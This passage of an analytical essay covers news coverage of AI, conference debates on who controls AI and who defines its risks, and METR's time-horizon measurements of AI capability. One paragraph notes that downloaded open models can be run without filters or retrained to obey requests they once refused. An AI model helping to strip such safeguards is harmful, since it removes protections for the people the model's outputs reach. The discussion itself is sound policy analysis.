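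### Plans, results and the names of products

The Danish study gives some support to Kao's point about announcements. A third of the articles were mainly about strategy and positioning, typically a company's plans for AI, while only 12% were mainly about economic and operational effects. A reporter who followed up on such plans might find results like those in a survey by the business organisation Dansk Erhverv. Among its members that use AI, 73% said it had made them more efficient, but only 27% said it had directly improved revenue or earnings.

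Only 27 of the 498 articles focused on companies that use little or no AI, although Eurostat figures imply that 58% of Danish companies did not use it in 2025. This is partly because a company that carries on as before rarely makes the news. But managers who read only about adopters could easily overestimate how far behind their own company is, as editors do when they read about other newsrooms.

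Kao's complaint about unspecified "AI" is harder to test. ChatGPT featured in 36% of the coverage in Carma's sample, so at least a third of it named a product. In *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, Nguyen and Wischnewski (2026) examined 18,032 articles that 15 outlets published between 2022 and 2024. Only about 9% centred on LLMs, and 82.5% of those mentioned ChatGPT. But an article can name a product without explaining it, and nobody counted how many of the other articles made clear what kind of software they were about.

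The same study partly tests McIntyre's remark about magic. Only 8.8% of the LLM articles described the models as having minds, for instance by writing that a chatbot "thinks", and some of those were attacks, such as calling chatbots "bullshitters". Only about 6% of the sentences with an LLM as their subject explicitly denied that it could act in the way described. Reporters therefore seem to rarely mystify LLMs by describing them as having minds, but they can also mystify readers with jargon, which the researchers did not measure.

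News organisations sometimes add to the confusion themselves. Staff at the Associated Press, for example, relabelled existing automation projects as AI, according to the special issue on hype.

### Who controls AI and who defines its risks

The conference's fourth panel discussed AI's effects on society as a whole. Max Kasy, an economist, was sceptical that AI would serve the public good. Investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI systems and data centres and want their money back, and Kasy expects that money to come from "ads, warfare and political control and surveillance". Kasy therefore thinks the important question is who controls the machines, not whether people will lose control of them.

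Keegan McBride was more worried about what a country loses by not taking AI seriously while others invest heavily in it. His worry is compatible with Kasy's, since a country could build its own AI industry and still leave a few companies in charge. They disagreed more directly about regulation. McBride doubted that it works, while Kasy wanted policies that spread power more evenly and give people affected by AI more say in how it operates.

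McBride's worry about falling behind is a much better argument against limiting how developers train models than against letting people appeal when a welfare office uses AI to refuse their claim. A country that limits training may drive developers abroad, but a right to appeal applies whichever country the software comes from.

Regulation can also cause harm. In the closing session, Ekaterina Hertog warned that banning teenagers from social media could normalize online age checks, reducing young people's privacy and exposing their identity documents to malicious sites.

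Natali Helberger, a law professor who co-wrote the introduction to the special issue on hype, objected that AI companies have the authority to decide what counts as a risk. A developer may test whether its model would help someone build a weapon but never examine what happens to a tenant whom a landlord's software wrongly rejects. Helberger said affected communities have no role in these assessments. She also feared a "legitimacy bubble", in which institutions present their regulations as promoting the public interest but lose people's trust.

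*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) suggests that news coverage could broaden the list of AI risks. It found that the press pays most attention to socioeconomic and environmental risks and less to those that arise when people interact with AI, such as relying on it too much. The emphasis differed between countries and, in the United States, with an outlet's politics. *Framing Generative AI* (Lee and Park, 2026) likewise found that the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal most often discussed societal and economic effects. Journalists therefore raise problems that a developer might leave out, but if chief executives are almost half of the commentators, companies also influence which risks the press discusses.

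Carina Prunkl warned about models that anyone can download and modify. ChatGPT and Gemini run on servers that OpenAI and Google control, so the companies can filter requests, close accounts and correct a fault for everyone at once. When someone downloads a model, the developer can't recall the copy, and that person can run it without the filter or train it on examples of obeying requests it used to refuse.

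Kasy's and Prunkl's concerns are in tension, because releasing a model openly takes some control away from large companies but also lets people run it without safeguards. Full Fact benefits from open release, since it runs its claim detector on a downloaded Google model. The risk depends on what the model can do, so a program that sorts sentences is harmless without safeguards, but one that can plan a cyberattack is not.

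### How fast AI is improving

McBride thought falling behind would be damaging, partly because "exponential functions are quite scary". Kasy replied that generative AI had advanced because of better training data and more computation, not because it had become smarter, and that an exponential explosion was unlikely "within the current paradigm".

Eight months later, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The paper reported that the length of tasks AI models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year.

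Length here means how long a task takes a skilled person, not how long the model works on it. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined a model's time horizon as the human completion time of tasks that it completes half the time. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, gives the same tasks to the model, and fits a curve to the results. In its simplest form, the chance of success is

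*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the time horizon and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 it was up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If *β* were 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed at 90% of three-hour tasks and 25% of 81-hour tasks.

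Growth with a constant doubling time is exponential, so on this measure McBride was right and Kasy was wrong. Kasy's explanation could still be correct, because the results may grow exponentially for as long as developers can afford to increase computation exponentially. An "explosion" might also mean something stronger, that AI speeds up AI research and the doubling time keeps shrinking. There is some evidence for that. Another METR study in November concluded that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

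The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon estimated at 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. This error would not affect the doubling time, because it would multiply every horizon by the same number. The doubling time would change if METR had used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, but the reanalysis could not test this.

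A tenfold increase in task length also doesn't always mean the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no scale of AI ability has equal units, as a thermometer does, so no chart can settle whether ability itself is growing exponentially. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to Kasy's claim that ability is not growing exponentially.

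The largest open question is how far the trend extends to work that a computer can't mark. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Much of journalism depends on this kind of judgement, such as deciding whether a source is lying or whether a story is worth six months' work. A time horizon measured mostly on software is a poor guide to when AI will be able to make those decisions.

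The doubling time matters less to McBride's argument than it first appears. A country one year behind would have models with a tenth of the leader's time horizon, but it would reach the leader's present level a year later. Falling behind therefore does the most harm if the leader can use that year to gain something lasting, such as a military advantage or control of a market.
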